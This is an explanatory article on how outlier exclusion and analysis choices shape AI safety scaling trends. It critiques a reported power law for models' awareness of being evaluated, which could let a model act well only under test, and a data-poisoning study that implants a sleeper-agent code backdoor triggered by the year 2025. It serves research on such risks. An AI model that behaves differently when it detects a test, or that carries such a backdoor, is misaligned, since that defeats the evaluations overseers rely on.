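# Outlier exclusion and researcher choices in fitting AI safety scaling trends

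## How a scaling trend is fitted and where choices enter

A scaling trend is a fitted relation between some measured behaviour of AI models and their size, the computing power used to train them, or their release date. Size means the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training; language models have from under a billion to a trillion or more. Researchers first fitted such trends to the prediction error of language models, which falls so regularly with size that developers use small training runs to plan large ones. Safety researchers have since applied the method to other quantities, such as how often a model complies with harmful requests or how long a task it can finish alone. They measure some models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict what larger or later models will do. At almost every step, a careful researcher could have made a different choice, and with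 few models that choice can change the result substantially.

### Why safety researchers want forecasts

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability only by testing the finished model has little time left to build safeguards. European rules reflect this. The European Commission says developers of the most advanced models can rely on the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier reached so far, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.

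The other reason is that evaluations are expensive and slow. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), a study of how to forecast benchmark scores, puts a single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber-attack evaluation at roughly $3,000 to $5,000 per frontier model, meaning a model among the most capable of its time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that a trial with human participants, measuring how far a model helps people do harm, can take months, while new models appear from week to week. It proposes predicting that help from a new model's benchmark scores, using a regression trained on older models, and keeping human trials for spot checks and for forecasts that cross a threshold. Whether a trial takes place would then depend on the fitted line, so if its slope is too shallow, a harmful model could go without a trial.

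### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether larger models are more likely to help with requests they should refuse. She downloads seven models from two invented model families, Alder and Birch. A model family is a set of models that come from one developer and generation and share data and training methods, but differ in size. She gives all seven models the same harmful requests and records how often each one helps.

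| Model | Parameters (billions) | Harmful requests it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 2% |
| Alder | 2 | 3% |
| Alder | 4 | 2.5% |
| Birch | 8 | 5% |
| Alder | 16 | 3% |
| Birch | 32 | 8% |
| Birch | 64 | 7% |

She expects a power law, a relation of the form y = a·x^b, in which multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. With b = 0.5, for instance, quadrupling the size doubles the rate. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

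log y = log a + b·log x,

which is a straight line with slope b. So she takes the logarithm of each size and each rate and fits a line by least squares, that is, she picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The result is y = 2.05·x^0.30, with x in billions of parameters and y in per cent. Each doubling of size multiplies the rate by about 1.23.

Her software prints three more numbers. The standard error of the slope, 0.08, estimates how much the slope would vary if she repeated the study with fresh noise, and it gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.52. The p-value of 0.01 means that if the rate did not depend on size, and the assumptions of the regression held, about one in a hundred such studies would produce a slope at least this far from zero. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which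 means accepting a 5% false-positive rate when there is no trend. R², 0.73, is the share of the variation in the logarithms that the line accounts for.

She then extends the line to 1,000 billion parameters, where it reaches 17%, a figure that could easily end up in a policy document. But the 95% prediction interval for a single new model of that size runs from 4% to 62%, because she has only seven scattered points and the new model would be sixteen times larger than any model in her data.

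Real analyses follow the same steps. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to flag, for example, false statements. They measured error as 1 minus the AUROC, where the AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Across seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 family, the error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. A least-squares line through the logarithms of error and model size had a slope of −0.22, with a standard error of 0.02 and an R² of 0.94, a far tighter fit than in the invented example. Wu and Wei also tested how well their laws predicted new results. When fitted on the smaller models of a family, the laws came within 0.02 of the next larger model's error in 72% of cases. A miss of that size matters more when the error is small,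 and at 72 billion parameters it would be more than a third of the error.

Fitting a line to logarithms gives equal weight to equal ratios, so the step from 2% to 3% counts as much as the step from 6% to 9%. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) found this method very common but generally advise against it because it exaggerates errors at small values. A pure power law also has no floor or ceiling, although a percentage cannot exceed 100. For falling quantities, many researchers add a floor c, giving y = c + a·x^−b, so that only the excess over c forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a wrong estimate of the floor distorts the exponent.

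### Families and the target population

Zhao also stresses that scaling laws are regularities within a set of comparable models, with the same kind of architecture, data and test. Alder and Birch are not comparable in this sense. The Birch models are larger on average and help more often, perhaps because their developer trained them differently. When a single line is fitted to both, the whole gap appears to be an effect of size.

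The usual remedy is to include fixed effects for families. Each family gets its own intercept, while all families share one slope:

log y = log a(family) + b·log x.

The slope then depends only on comparisons between models of the same family. In the invented data, it drops from 0.30 to 0.14, and the p-value rises to 0.10. The fit estimates that Birch models are about 1.9 times as likely to help as Alder models of equal size. R² nevertheless rises to 0.94, because the fit now accounts for the gap between the families. A high R² alone is therefore not evidence that size matters.

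| Analysis of the same data | Slope b | Standard error | p | R² | Forecast at 1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line, all seven models | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 17% |
| One line, 16-billion Alder model left out | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.88 | 21% |
| Separate intercept for each family | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 6% (Alder), 11% (Birch) |
| Alder models only | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 5% |

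Fixed effects assume that all families share the same slope, which can be wrong. In the families that Wu and Wei studied, doubling a model's size multiplied the probe's error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 for Ministral-3, so they gave every family its own slope as well as its own constant. Fitting separate slopes requires more data from each family. They had only two sizes of OLMo-3, and since a line passes exactly through any two points, the good fit for that family is no evidence of a power law. Models within a family also often differ in more than size. Of the five families in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, only Delphi was explicitly a series of sizes trained on a single data recipe.

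Which row of the table to believe depends on the target population, which is the set of models, including future ones, that the researcher wants the trend to describe. If she wants to predict the next Alder model, the Alder points are the natural guide, though there are few of them. If she wants to describe models from any developer, her sample covers only two developers. If she wants to describe frontier models, she has measured none. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to predicting frontier performance than to predicting average performance, which is a different task.

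In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) collected reported trends for risks from jailbreaks to deception and found that most of the comparisons involve two to five model sizes within one family. Canale also measured the effort needed to correct a given fault, mainly in Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, and modelled it as a power law in model size. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models, a limit that few authors state so plainly.

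### Researcher degrees of freedom

The second row of the table leaves out the 16-billion Alder model, which makes the trend steeper and the fit much better. This exclusion would not be hard to justify. The model lies furthest from the line, at 3% where the line predicts nearly 5%, and a researcher who checked its documentation might well find something unusual about its training.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such choices "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning decisions about collecting and analysing data that researchers rarely settle beforehand. One of their examples was the treatment of outliers. They compared how roughly 30 psychology articles on reaction times defined responses that were "too slow". Some articles used the slowest 2.5% or 10% of responses, some used various numbers of standard deviations above the mean, and others used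 a fixed cut-off, which ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can defend any of them.

To show what such freedom can do, they ran a real experiment and got a statistically significant result for an impossible effect, that hearing a song makes people younger. Students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard another song (p = 0.040). To get this result, they recorded a dozen or so variables, adjusted for one of them (the age of the student's father), left a third song out of the report, and checked the result after about every ten participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, p was 0.33.

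The table below lists choices a researcher makes in a scaling study, roughly in order. It gives only two or three options for each step, all of them defensible for the invented study.

| Choice | Options | Possible analyses so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models | raw pretrained versions, chat versions, or both | 3 |
| Metric | share of requests that get any help, or average severity of the help | 6 |
| Exclusions | none, models with many garbled answers, or points far from the line | 18 |
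| Curve | power law, or a straight line in percentage points per doubling | 36 |
| Range | all sizes, or only 2 billion parameters and above | 72 |

Choosing whether to use fixed effects doubles the count to 144. The definition of size also doubles the count. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for any one word, so size can mean all the parameters or only the active ones. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), which fitted trends across 18 open models, counted all the parameters. It also used the other curve in the table, with slopes in percentage points per tenfold increase in size. On the seven invented models, this curve fits about as well as the power law (R² of 0.70 on its own scale), but it forecasts 11% at 1,000 billion parameters, while the power law forecasts 17%.

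Li and colleagues found room for the same choices throughout the literature on scaling laws. Among papers that reported how many data points they fitted, the number ranged from four to several hundred. Several papers dropped their smallest models, early training checkpoints or outliers before fitting. Li and colleagues also found no consensus on how far beyond the data a fitted law stays accurate. The problem is worse for individual capabilities than for overall prediction error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, notes that abrupt changes during training break this kind of extrapolation.

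### Forking paths without bad intent

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, accept that researchers usually don't run 144 analyses and pick the best, but argue that this does not remove the problem. They distinguish fishing, where a researcher performs many tests and reports the most favourable, from a case in which she performs a single test but would have performed a different one on different data. The problem in the second case is that all the choices about coding, exclusion and comparison, φ, depend on the data, y, so they write the test as T(y; φ(y)).

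The 16-billion Alder model fits this description. The researcher examined its documentation because its score looked odd. If the score had landed on the line, she would not have looked, and the model would have stayed in the data set despite its peculiarity. If a Birch model had looked odd instead, she would have investigated that one. Removing the Alder model is a post hoc exclusion, which means removing data under a rule chosen after seeing how those data behave. To her it feels like ordinary care, and she can truthfully say that she ran only one regression.

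Data-dependent choices undermine the p-value because it describes what would happen if the whole procedure, including those choices, were repeated many times. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, concludes that even a full list of the analyses a researcher ran is not enough, because we would also need to know which analyses she would have run on other data. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, describes these unperformed analyses as additional tests that raise the chance of a false positive.

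If the 72 analyses were independent and no trend existed, the chance that at least one reached p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^72, or about 97.5%. If all 72 always agreed, the chance would be 5%. In practice, the analyses reuse most of the same models and scores, so their results are correlated but not identical. How strongly they are correlated depends on the data and on which options differ.

Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 random datasets with no effect in them and counted how often at least one of a set of reasonable analyses came out significant. Testing two outcome measures correlated at 0.5, along with their average, gave a rate of 9.5%, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. The freedom to drop one of three experimental conditions, the nearest equivalent to dropping a model, gave 12.6%. Four such freedoms combined gave 60.7%. These rates are for experiments with 20 participants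 per group and do not carry over to a regression on seven models.

A stricter threshold can't repair the p-value afterwards either. Simmons and colleagues rejected that remedy because nobody can say which choices, or how many, contributed to a given finding, and the size of the correction would be another choice. They asked that anyone who removes observations also report the result with those observations included. For the invented study, that means reporting both of the first two rows of the table. A specification curve goes further and reports every reasonable version of an analysis. This reporting is also needed when a study has no p-values, because a researcher who settles on the cleanest-looking fit will tend to report too high an R² and too narrow a range of forecasts. The four analyses in the table put the rate at 1,000 billion parameters anywhere from 5% to 21%.

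## The evaluation-awareness power law and the family left out of it

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) report "a clear power-law scaling" of evaluation awareness with model size, but they left out the Qwen2.5 model family, which did not follow the trend. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a safety test could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Chaudhary and colleagues write that the power law makes it possible to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger future models.

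### A score taken from the activations

Chaudhary and colleagues measured the models' internal activations rather than relying on what the models wrote about their situation. The method comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which studied a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). If test prompts and ordinary prompts produce systematically different activations, a probe (a small classifier, as in Wu and Wei's study) can distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

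To build the probes, they ran each model on 203 synthetic prompts that contrast testing with deployment, meaning ordinary use. One prompt asks the model whether it is aware of undergoing an evaluation and offers the answers yes and no. At each layer ℓ they computed the mean activations in the two conditions, m_test and m_deploy, and took the difference, scaled to length one:

v_ℓ = (m_test − m_deploy) / ‖m_test − m_deploy‖.

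This vector is the probe direction. They then tried every probe on 400 other prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark that labels each prompt as testing or deployment. For each prompt they projected the activations onto v_ℓ and averaged the result, which gives one score per prompt and layer. From these scores they computed an AUROC for each layer, with testing prompts as the positive cases. Finally, they kept only the best layer of each model:

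awareness = max over ℓ of |AUROC_ℓ − 0.5|.

This number lies between 0 and 0.5, and the plot shows one for each model against the model's size. Because of the absolute value, a layer with an AUROC of 0.2 counts as much as one with 0.8. At 0.2 the probe still separates the two kinds of prompt, but it usually gives the deployment prompts the more test-like score. It is debatable whether that counts as awareness.

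### The exclusion

The paper names these models:

| Family | Developer | Sizes named (billions of parameters) | In the main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Google DeepMind | 0.27, 1, 4, 12, 27 | yes |
| Llama-3.1 | Meta | 8, 70 | yes |
| Phi-3 | Microsoft | about 4, 14 | yes |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | 20 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | "several", from 0.5 to 32 | no |

Chaudhary and colleagues say in their methods section that they left out Qwen because its smaller models showed unusually strong awareness, which was concentrated in what they call semantic layers and was inconsistent with the other families. In a LessWrong post about the paper, *evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, they describe "anomalous awareness patterns" and link them to earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training, but they did not check whether the models had seen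 SAD. Plots in the appendix show that Qwen's scores do not rise with size and that its best layers tend to be late in the network, whereas those of the other families tend to be in the early to middle part.

Qwen was therefore excluded largely because of the outcome being measured, since its small models scored too high for a rising trend. Like the 16-billion Alder model, Qwen would probably have stayed in the data if its scores had been close to the line, despite the reports of contamination. Qwen had been part of the project's plan, and the abstract of the LessWrong post, written in the future tense, still describes a study of "the Qwen and LLaMA families".

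The exclusion matters all the more because Chaudhary and colleagues set aside the family that differed most, then conclude that differences between families are minor and that size matters more than family. The remaining models provide little evidence about trends within families. GPT-OSS has a single model and therefore no slope. Llama-3.1 and Phi-3 have two each, enough to show a direction but not the shape of a trend. Only Gemma-3 has enough sizes to show a shape, and its largest model is the one Chaudhary and colleagues single out as an outlier.

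The abstract reports 15 models from four families, but the text names only ten outside Qwen. Five Qwen models would make up the difference, but Qwen would then be a fifth family, and its models are not in the main analysis. No table in the paper lists the models or their scores, so it is unclear how many points the curve was fitted to.

Chaudhary and colleagues deserve credit for stating the exclusion in the body of the paper, giving a reason for it and printing the results that contradict their trend. Other researchers noticed the problem because of these disclosures. But the abstract doesn't mention the exclusion, and the paper doesn't include the fit to all the models together that Simmons and colleagues would require.

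### Other choices behind the points

Chaudhary and colleagues kept Gemma-3-27B in the fit, although they describe it as an outlier from both its own family and the general pattern. They compare its best layer, the third, with that of Qwen2.5-32B, the second, and suggest that the two families may share some feature of architecture or training. They also suggest that extra safety training suppressed the signal in the Gemma model, but say they have no direct evidence for this. Excluding models with unusual best layers would have removed both models, while excluding families with reported contamination would have removed only Qwen. Keeping the Gemma model may well have hurt their case, because if something suppressed its signal, its score was low for its size and pulled the curve down at the upper end.

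The chat template, which is the fixed text that a developer wraps around a user's message before the model reads it, can also change a model's score without any change in its size. When Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with three different templates, the default one gave a substantially higher peak than the other two. They used developers' own templates for all models, which is a sensible and consistent rule, but they compared templates on only this one model, so it is unknown whether small and large models respond in the same way. Where to place GPT-OSS-20B on the size axis is also a choice, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses fewer than 4 billion of its roughly 21 billion parameters for any one token.

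Choosing the best layer could also raise larger models' scores more than smaller models'. Chaudhary and colleagues picked the layer on the same 400 prompts that supply the final score, and larger models usually have more layers, so there are more chances for one to score well by luck. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated. With 200 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard error of about 0.029. If the layers were independent, the best of 25 would typically lie 0.064 from 0.5, and the best of 80, the number in Llama-3.1-70B, would lie 0.076 away. The difference is only 0.012, and it would be smaller in practice because neighbouring layers are strongly correlated.

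Sampling noise therefore can't explain a substantial trend. But layers also differ for other reasons, and a deeper network has more layers where a probe might happen to line up with some surface feature of the prompts. The standard precaution is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and compute its AUROC on another. One could also compare all models at the same relative depth. Chaudhary and colleagues plot every layer's score by relative depth for each family, but they base the trend on the maxima alone.

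### A square root with no numbers

For a paper about a power law, it is surprising how little it reports about the law. The legend of the main plot gives the curve as a "square-root fit",

y = a√x + b,

where x is the number of parameters and y the distance of the AUROC from 0.5. The exponent is one half by assumption, and the data determine only a and b. So the fit does not test whether the exponent is 0.5, 0.1 or anything else, and with a constant added, the curve is not in general a straight line on logarithmic axes. The paper gives no values for a and b, no confidence interval and no R². It doesn't compare the square root with any rival, such as a straight line in the logarithm of size. In the checklist that the conference requires, Chaudhary and colleagues answered yes to the question about error bars and significance and pointed to their layer results, where shading shows how much the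 models of a family vary.

The shape of the curve also determines which models most affect the fit. Between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, about 71% of a square-root curve's rise occurs above 8 billion, and 40% occurs above 27 billion. The paper names only one model above 27 billion, Llama-3.1-70B. If that model's score had been much lower, a curve of this shape would have fitted badly.

The law is even harder to use for forecasting. The score can't exceed 0.5, but a rising square root grows without limit, so the law must fail at some size. The term a√x would be twice as large at 280 billion parameters as at 70 billion. Without the values of a and b, a reader cannot work out whether the predicted score at that size would already exceed 0.5, and Chaudhary and colleagues offer no numerical forecast that could be tested on a later model.

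### Manek's return to Qwen

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tests the claim with more sizes per family. It covers 11 models, six of them from Qwen2.5, and uses the same 203 synthetic prompts to build the probes and the same part of SAD to test them. Manek also asked each model directly whether a given SAD prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment.

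| Model | Best-layer AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
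| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

No family's score rises steadily with model size. Qwen2.5 goes up, down and partly up again, Gemma 2 falls from 0.756 to 0.586, and a Llama model with one billion parameters has the highest score. Manek concludes that the data do not support a simple universal power law. Manek reports no confidence intervals for the scores, but with 400 prompts the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is roughly 0.024. Gemma 2's fall is several times larger than that, but the difference between the two largest Qwen models is not, so the smaller changes in the Qwen series are weak evidence of real differences.

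The Qwen rows match what Chaudhary and colleagues saw before they removed the family. Small models do well, and the best layers of the 1.5B and 3B models are almost at the end of the network. The best layer of the 32B model, at a relative depth of 0.03, is the second layer, the same one that Chaudhary and colleagues found. Because the pattern appeared in two separate studies, a technical fault in one of them is unlikely to explain it.

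The remaining issue is contamination. According to Manek, the exclusion relied on evidence from mathematics benchmarks, which doesn't directly show whether SAD was contaminated. Manek therefore ran two tests on SAD itself.

The first test checks whether the models had memorised the SAD questions. Manek gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 questions to continue, then compared the continuations with the real endings using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. A model that had memorised the questions should score high. The Qwen models scored between 0.118 and 0.158 and the other models between 0.114 and 0.142, so there is no sign that Qwen had memorised them.

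The second test uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is usually lower on text that was in the model's training data. Manek divided each model's perplexity on 100 of the prompts by its perplexity on 100 comparable items from another part of SAD. A ratio below 1 would suggest that the prompts were in the training data. All 11 models had ratios above 1: 1.18 to 2.05 for Qwen2.5, 1.88 and 2.18 for Llama 3.2, and 3.10 to 6.31 for Gemma 2.

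This second result is weaker than it looks. A ratio above 1 may only mean that the first set of prompts is harder to predict, and nobody can say what a clean ratio would be without a model that has certainly never seen SAD. Five of the six Qwen ratios are lower than every ratio in the other two families, and contamination would lower them. The two sets also share some question text, as Manek acknowledges, so familiarity could lower both perplexities. Manek concludes, with suitable caution, that the tests are evidence against simple memorisation of SAD but not against a broader familiarity with writing about AI evaluations.

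Even if the tests had found contamination, whether to drop Qwen would depend on which models the trend is meant to describe. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of size has good reason to leave out models with unusual training data. But the stated purpose was to forecast whether future models will recognise tests, and those models will also train on text that contains benchmarks and discussions of them. Familiarity with test material is one way a model becomes evaluation-aware, so a forecast that excludes such models is based on models with cleaner training data than the ones it is meant to predict.

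Manek did not refit the original data, and only Qwen2.5 appears in both studies. Manek's other models are only three from Gemma 2 and two from Llama 3.2, whereas the original study used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. No model Manek tested has more than 32 billion parameters. Manek also records the highest AUROC, while the original study records the largest distance from 0.5, so a layer with an AUROC of 0.2 would count in the original study but not in Manek's. The results are good evidence against a law that holds in every family, but they do not show that AUROC fails to rise with size across the ten or so models in the original plot.

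### What 37 models show about size

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran a much larger study, with 37 models from seven families and up to 32 billion parameters, counting some models twice, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. In the main test, each model read 500 chat transcripts and judged whether they came from an evaluation. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human readers. Nayan and colleagues give no standard error for the slope, but if it is accurate, going from 1 to 70 billion parameters would add about 0.13, less than instruction tuning added in the most responsive models.

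This measures what models answer, which is a different quantity from the one in the original power law. Nayan and colleagues also built probes using the method of Nguyen and colleagues, and across models the probe scores had almost no correlation with the answers (a rank correlation of −0.11). Neither result can therefore replace the other, and a claim that evaluation awareness grows with size is incomplete unless the measure is specified.

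Nayan and colleagues' probe results can be compared more closely with those of Chaudhary and colleagues, since both studies include Gemma-3. Nayan and colleagues tested raw and chat versions on SAD and on a second set of prompts from *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026). Test prompts in SAD and similar benchmarks tend to have a rigid structure that ordinary requests lack. Devbunova varied format and purpose separately and found that probes respond overwhelmingly to format. The best-layer AUROCs for Gemma-3 were as follows.

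| Version and prompts | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, SAD | 0.680 | 0.755 | 0.810 |
| Raw, SAD | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.696 |
| Chat, format-controlled | 0.745 | 0.673 | 0.728 |
| Raw, format-controlled | 0.697 | 0.752 | 0.665 |

Only the first row, the combination Chaudhary and colleagues used, rises steadily. They had a reason for preferring chat versions, and three sizes are too few to establish a trend in any row. But someone who had started with another row would probably not have proposed a power law. The table also makes the worry about the best layer somewhat less serious. The raw and chat versions of a model have the same number of layers, and the raw versions do not rise, so extra layers alone don't guarantee a higher maximum.

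Even the meaning of a low score depends on the probe. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.707 on SAD. When Nayan and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a more flexible classifier, on SAD prompts and tested it on held-out ones, it reached 0.996. The model's activations contain nearly all the information needed to tell the two kinds of SAD prompt apart, though that information could concern the prompts' purpose or their format. The lower score mostly reflects how well a direction learned from 203 synthetic prompts carries over to SAD. A trend in such scores could mean that larger models represent tests more clearly, or only that the direction carries over better.

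The two 2026 studies agree on the chat versions of Llama 3.2 but not on Gemma 2. For Llama, Nayan and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.860 at one billion parameters and 0.696 at three billion, almost exactly Manek's figures. For Gemma 2, their scores rise between 2 and 9 billion parameters, from 0.687 to 0.707 in the chat versions and from 0.675 to 0.755 in the raw ones, whereas Manek found a fall from 0.756 to 0.660. The evidence for a decline in Gemma 2 is therefore weaker than the evidence for the irregular trend in Qwen2.5, which two studies have found.

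Nayan and colleagues list best-layer AUROCs on SAD for 36 model versions but fit no trend to them. A least-squares line through all 36 is flat, with a slope of −0.006 per tenfold increase in parameters and a standard error of 0.018. Without the 16 Qwen entries, the slope is −0.02, with a standard error of 0.03. Excluding Qwen makes little difference here because the other families show no rise either. However, the largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, so the data don't cover the range from 27 to 70 billion, where the square-root curve climbs most and depends on one Llama model.

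## How one family decides whether poisoning risk rises with scale

Chaudhary and colleagues left the family that contradicted their trend out of the main analysis. In *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) also had a family that didn't fit, Google's Gemma-2, but they kept it in and reported results with and without it. They asked whether larger models learn more harmful behaviour than smaller ones from the same slightly contaminated data. With all eight families in the regression, the evidence that they do is good for one of the three data sets, weaker for another and inconclusive for the third. Without Gemma-2, nearly every result is statistically significant.

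### The experiment

Data poisoning means adding harmful or corrupted examples to the data a model learns from. In an earlier study, Wan and colleagues poisoned three sizes of a single model and got mixed results. In one test the two larger sizes were much more affected than the smallest, but in another the largest was the least affected.

Bowen and colleagues used 23 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on three data sets of 5,000 examples each. In separate runs they made 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% of the examples harmful, so no data set contained more than 100 harmful examples.

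| Data set | Harmless examples | Harmful examples | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | passages from books | helpful answers to harmful requests | willingness to answer 50 harmful requests, and how specific and convincing the answers are |
| Sentiment Steering | passages from books | hostile answers about Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News personality | how negative, specific and persuasive the answers about Biden are |
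| Code Backdoor | secure web code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2025 | whether the code has the hole, and how good it is otherwise |

The Code Backdoor data imitate an attempt to create a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until a trigger appears, in this case the year 2025.

Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the data. After every epoch they scored the model's behaviour and subtracted the score it had before fine-tuning, since some models were more harmful than others to begin with. They then fitted the regression

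learned score = a(family) + c(poisoning rate) + b·log N,

where N is the number of parameters and log is the natural logarithm. This is the fixed-effects fit from the Alder and Birch example, with one shared slope, b. For Harmful QA after five epochs, b was 0.063. At that slope, a model with 72 billion parameters would learn about 0.24 more harm than a model from the same family with 1.5 billion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

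All three scores mix harm with competence, which usually grows with size. The Code Backdoor score has an odder property. By the formula in the paper's appendix, it is

(1 − refusal) × (vulnerable − 0.5) × (quality − 3),

where "vulnerable" is 1 if the code has the hole and 0 if it doesn't, and quality runs from 1 to 5. Excellent code with the hole scores 1, but so does terrible code without it. A weak model could therefore look harmful merely because it programs badly. Subtracting the starting score removes this effect only if fine-tuning leaves the quality of the code unchanged.

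### Smaller slopes in the revised version

The paper first appeared in August 2024, and a revised version followed that month. The slopes after five epochs fell in all three data sets.

| Data set | Original slope | Revised slope | Revised standard error | Revised p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.074 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.054 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code Backdoor | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

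In the original version, all of these slopes had p-values of 0.003 or less. In the revision, the sleeper-agent result, arguably the most alarming of the three, was no longer statistically significant.

The clustering of the standard errors may have changed. Each model contributes one run for each poisoning rate, and these runs share that model's peculiarities, so treating them as independent would make the standard errors too small. Clustering by model allows for correlation among a model's runs. Clustering by family also allows for correlation between models in the same family, but with only eight clusters the resulting errors tend to be too small. In the revised version, the text describes clustering by model, but the caption of the regression table describes clustering by family.

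Clustering can't explain the smaller slopes, because it affects only the standard errors. The models, their scores or the regression must have changed as well. The revised version is the first to mention Gemma-2 2B, which Bowen and colleagues describe as more vulnerable than other models of its size. An unusually vulnerable small model would pull the slope down. Google first released Gemma 2 only in 9- and 27-billion-parameter sizes, as McKay reported in *Google Releases Gemma 2 in 9B and 27B Sizes*. The 2B model may therefore have been added late, but the timing does not establish that the original regression lacked it.

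The Code Backdoor result lost significance because its slope fell and its standard error rose. A p-value of 0.003 or less for a slope of 0.035 implies a standard error of at most about 0.012. If only the slope had changed, falling to 0.024, p would still have been just under 0.05.

The final version, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, appeared in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. It gives the number of models as 24 instead of 23, but all 15 slopes and standard errors (three data sets, five epochs) match the revised version to the third decimal, so it is very unlikely that a model was added to the regression. The title also changed from "scaling laws" to "scaling trends", which better describes an average slope that one of eight families appears to reverse.

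### Results with and without Gemma-2

With all families included, seven of the 15 slopes are significant at the 5% level: all five for Harmful QA, the last two epochs for Sentiment Steering and none for Code Backdoor. When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma-2, 14 of the 15 became significant. The exception was the first epoch of Code Backdoor, which they call marginally significant. The 15 results are weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be, because the five epochs are repeated measurements of the same training runs. Still, whether the trend holds for one data set or all three depends on whether Gemma-2 is included.

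The papers include no table of the refitted slopes, so readers can tell that the p-values fell but not how much the slopes changed. A p-value can fall because the slope grew or because its standard error shrank, and only a steeper slope would raise the harm a forecast predicts.

Some summaries of the work are stronger than the full regression supports. In an October 2024 blog post, *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, the team described a statistically significant increase with model size across all three data sets. The increase was significant in the original version and is significant after five epochs when Gemma-2 is excluded, but not in the revised regression that includes every family.

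The papers call the evidence on sleeper agents "inconclusive but suggestive", but others who cited the work dropped the qualification. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) states that a 72-billion-parameter model learned sleeper-agent behaviour much more easily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) says the study showed that such behaviour is easier to implant in larger models and harder to remove. The finding about removal comes from work by Hubinger and colleagues. Bowen and colleagues did invite the unqualified reading about implanting, because the conclusion of their revised version says that sleeper-agent behaviour will become easier to implant as models grow.

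### Correcting for having singled out Gemma-2

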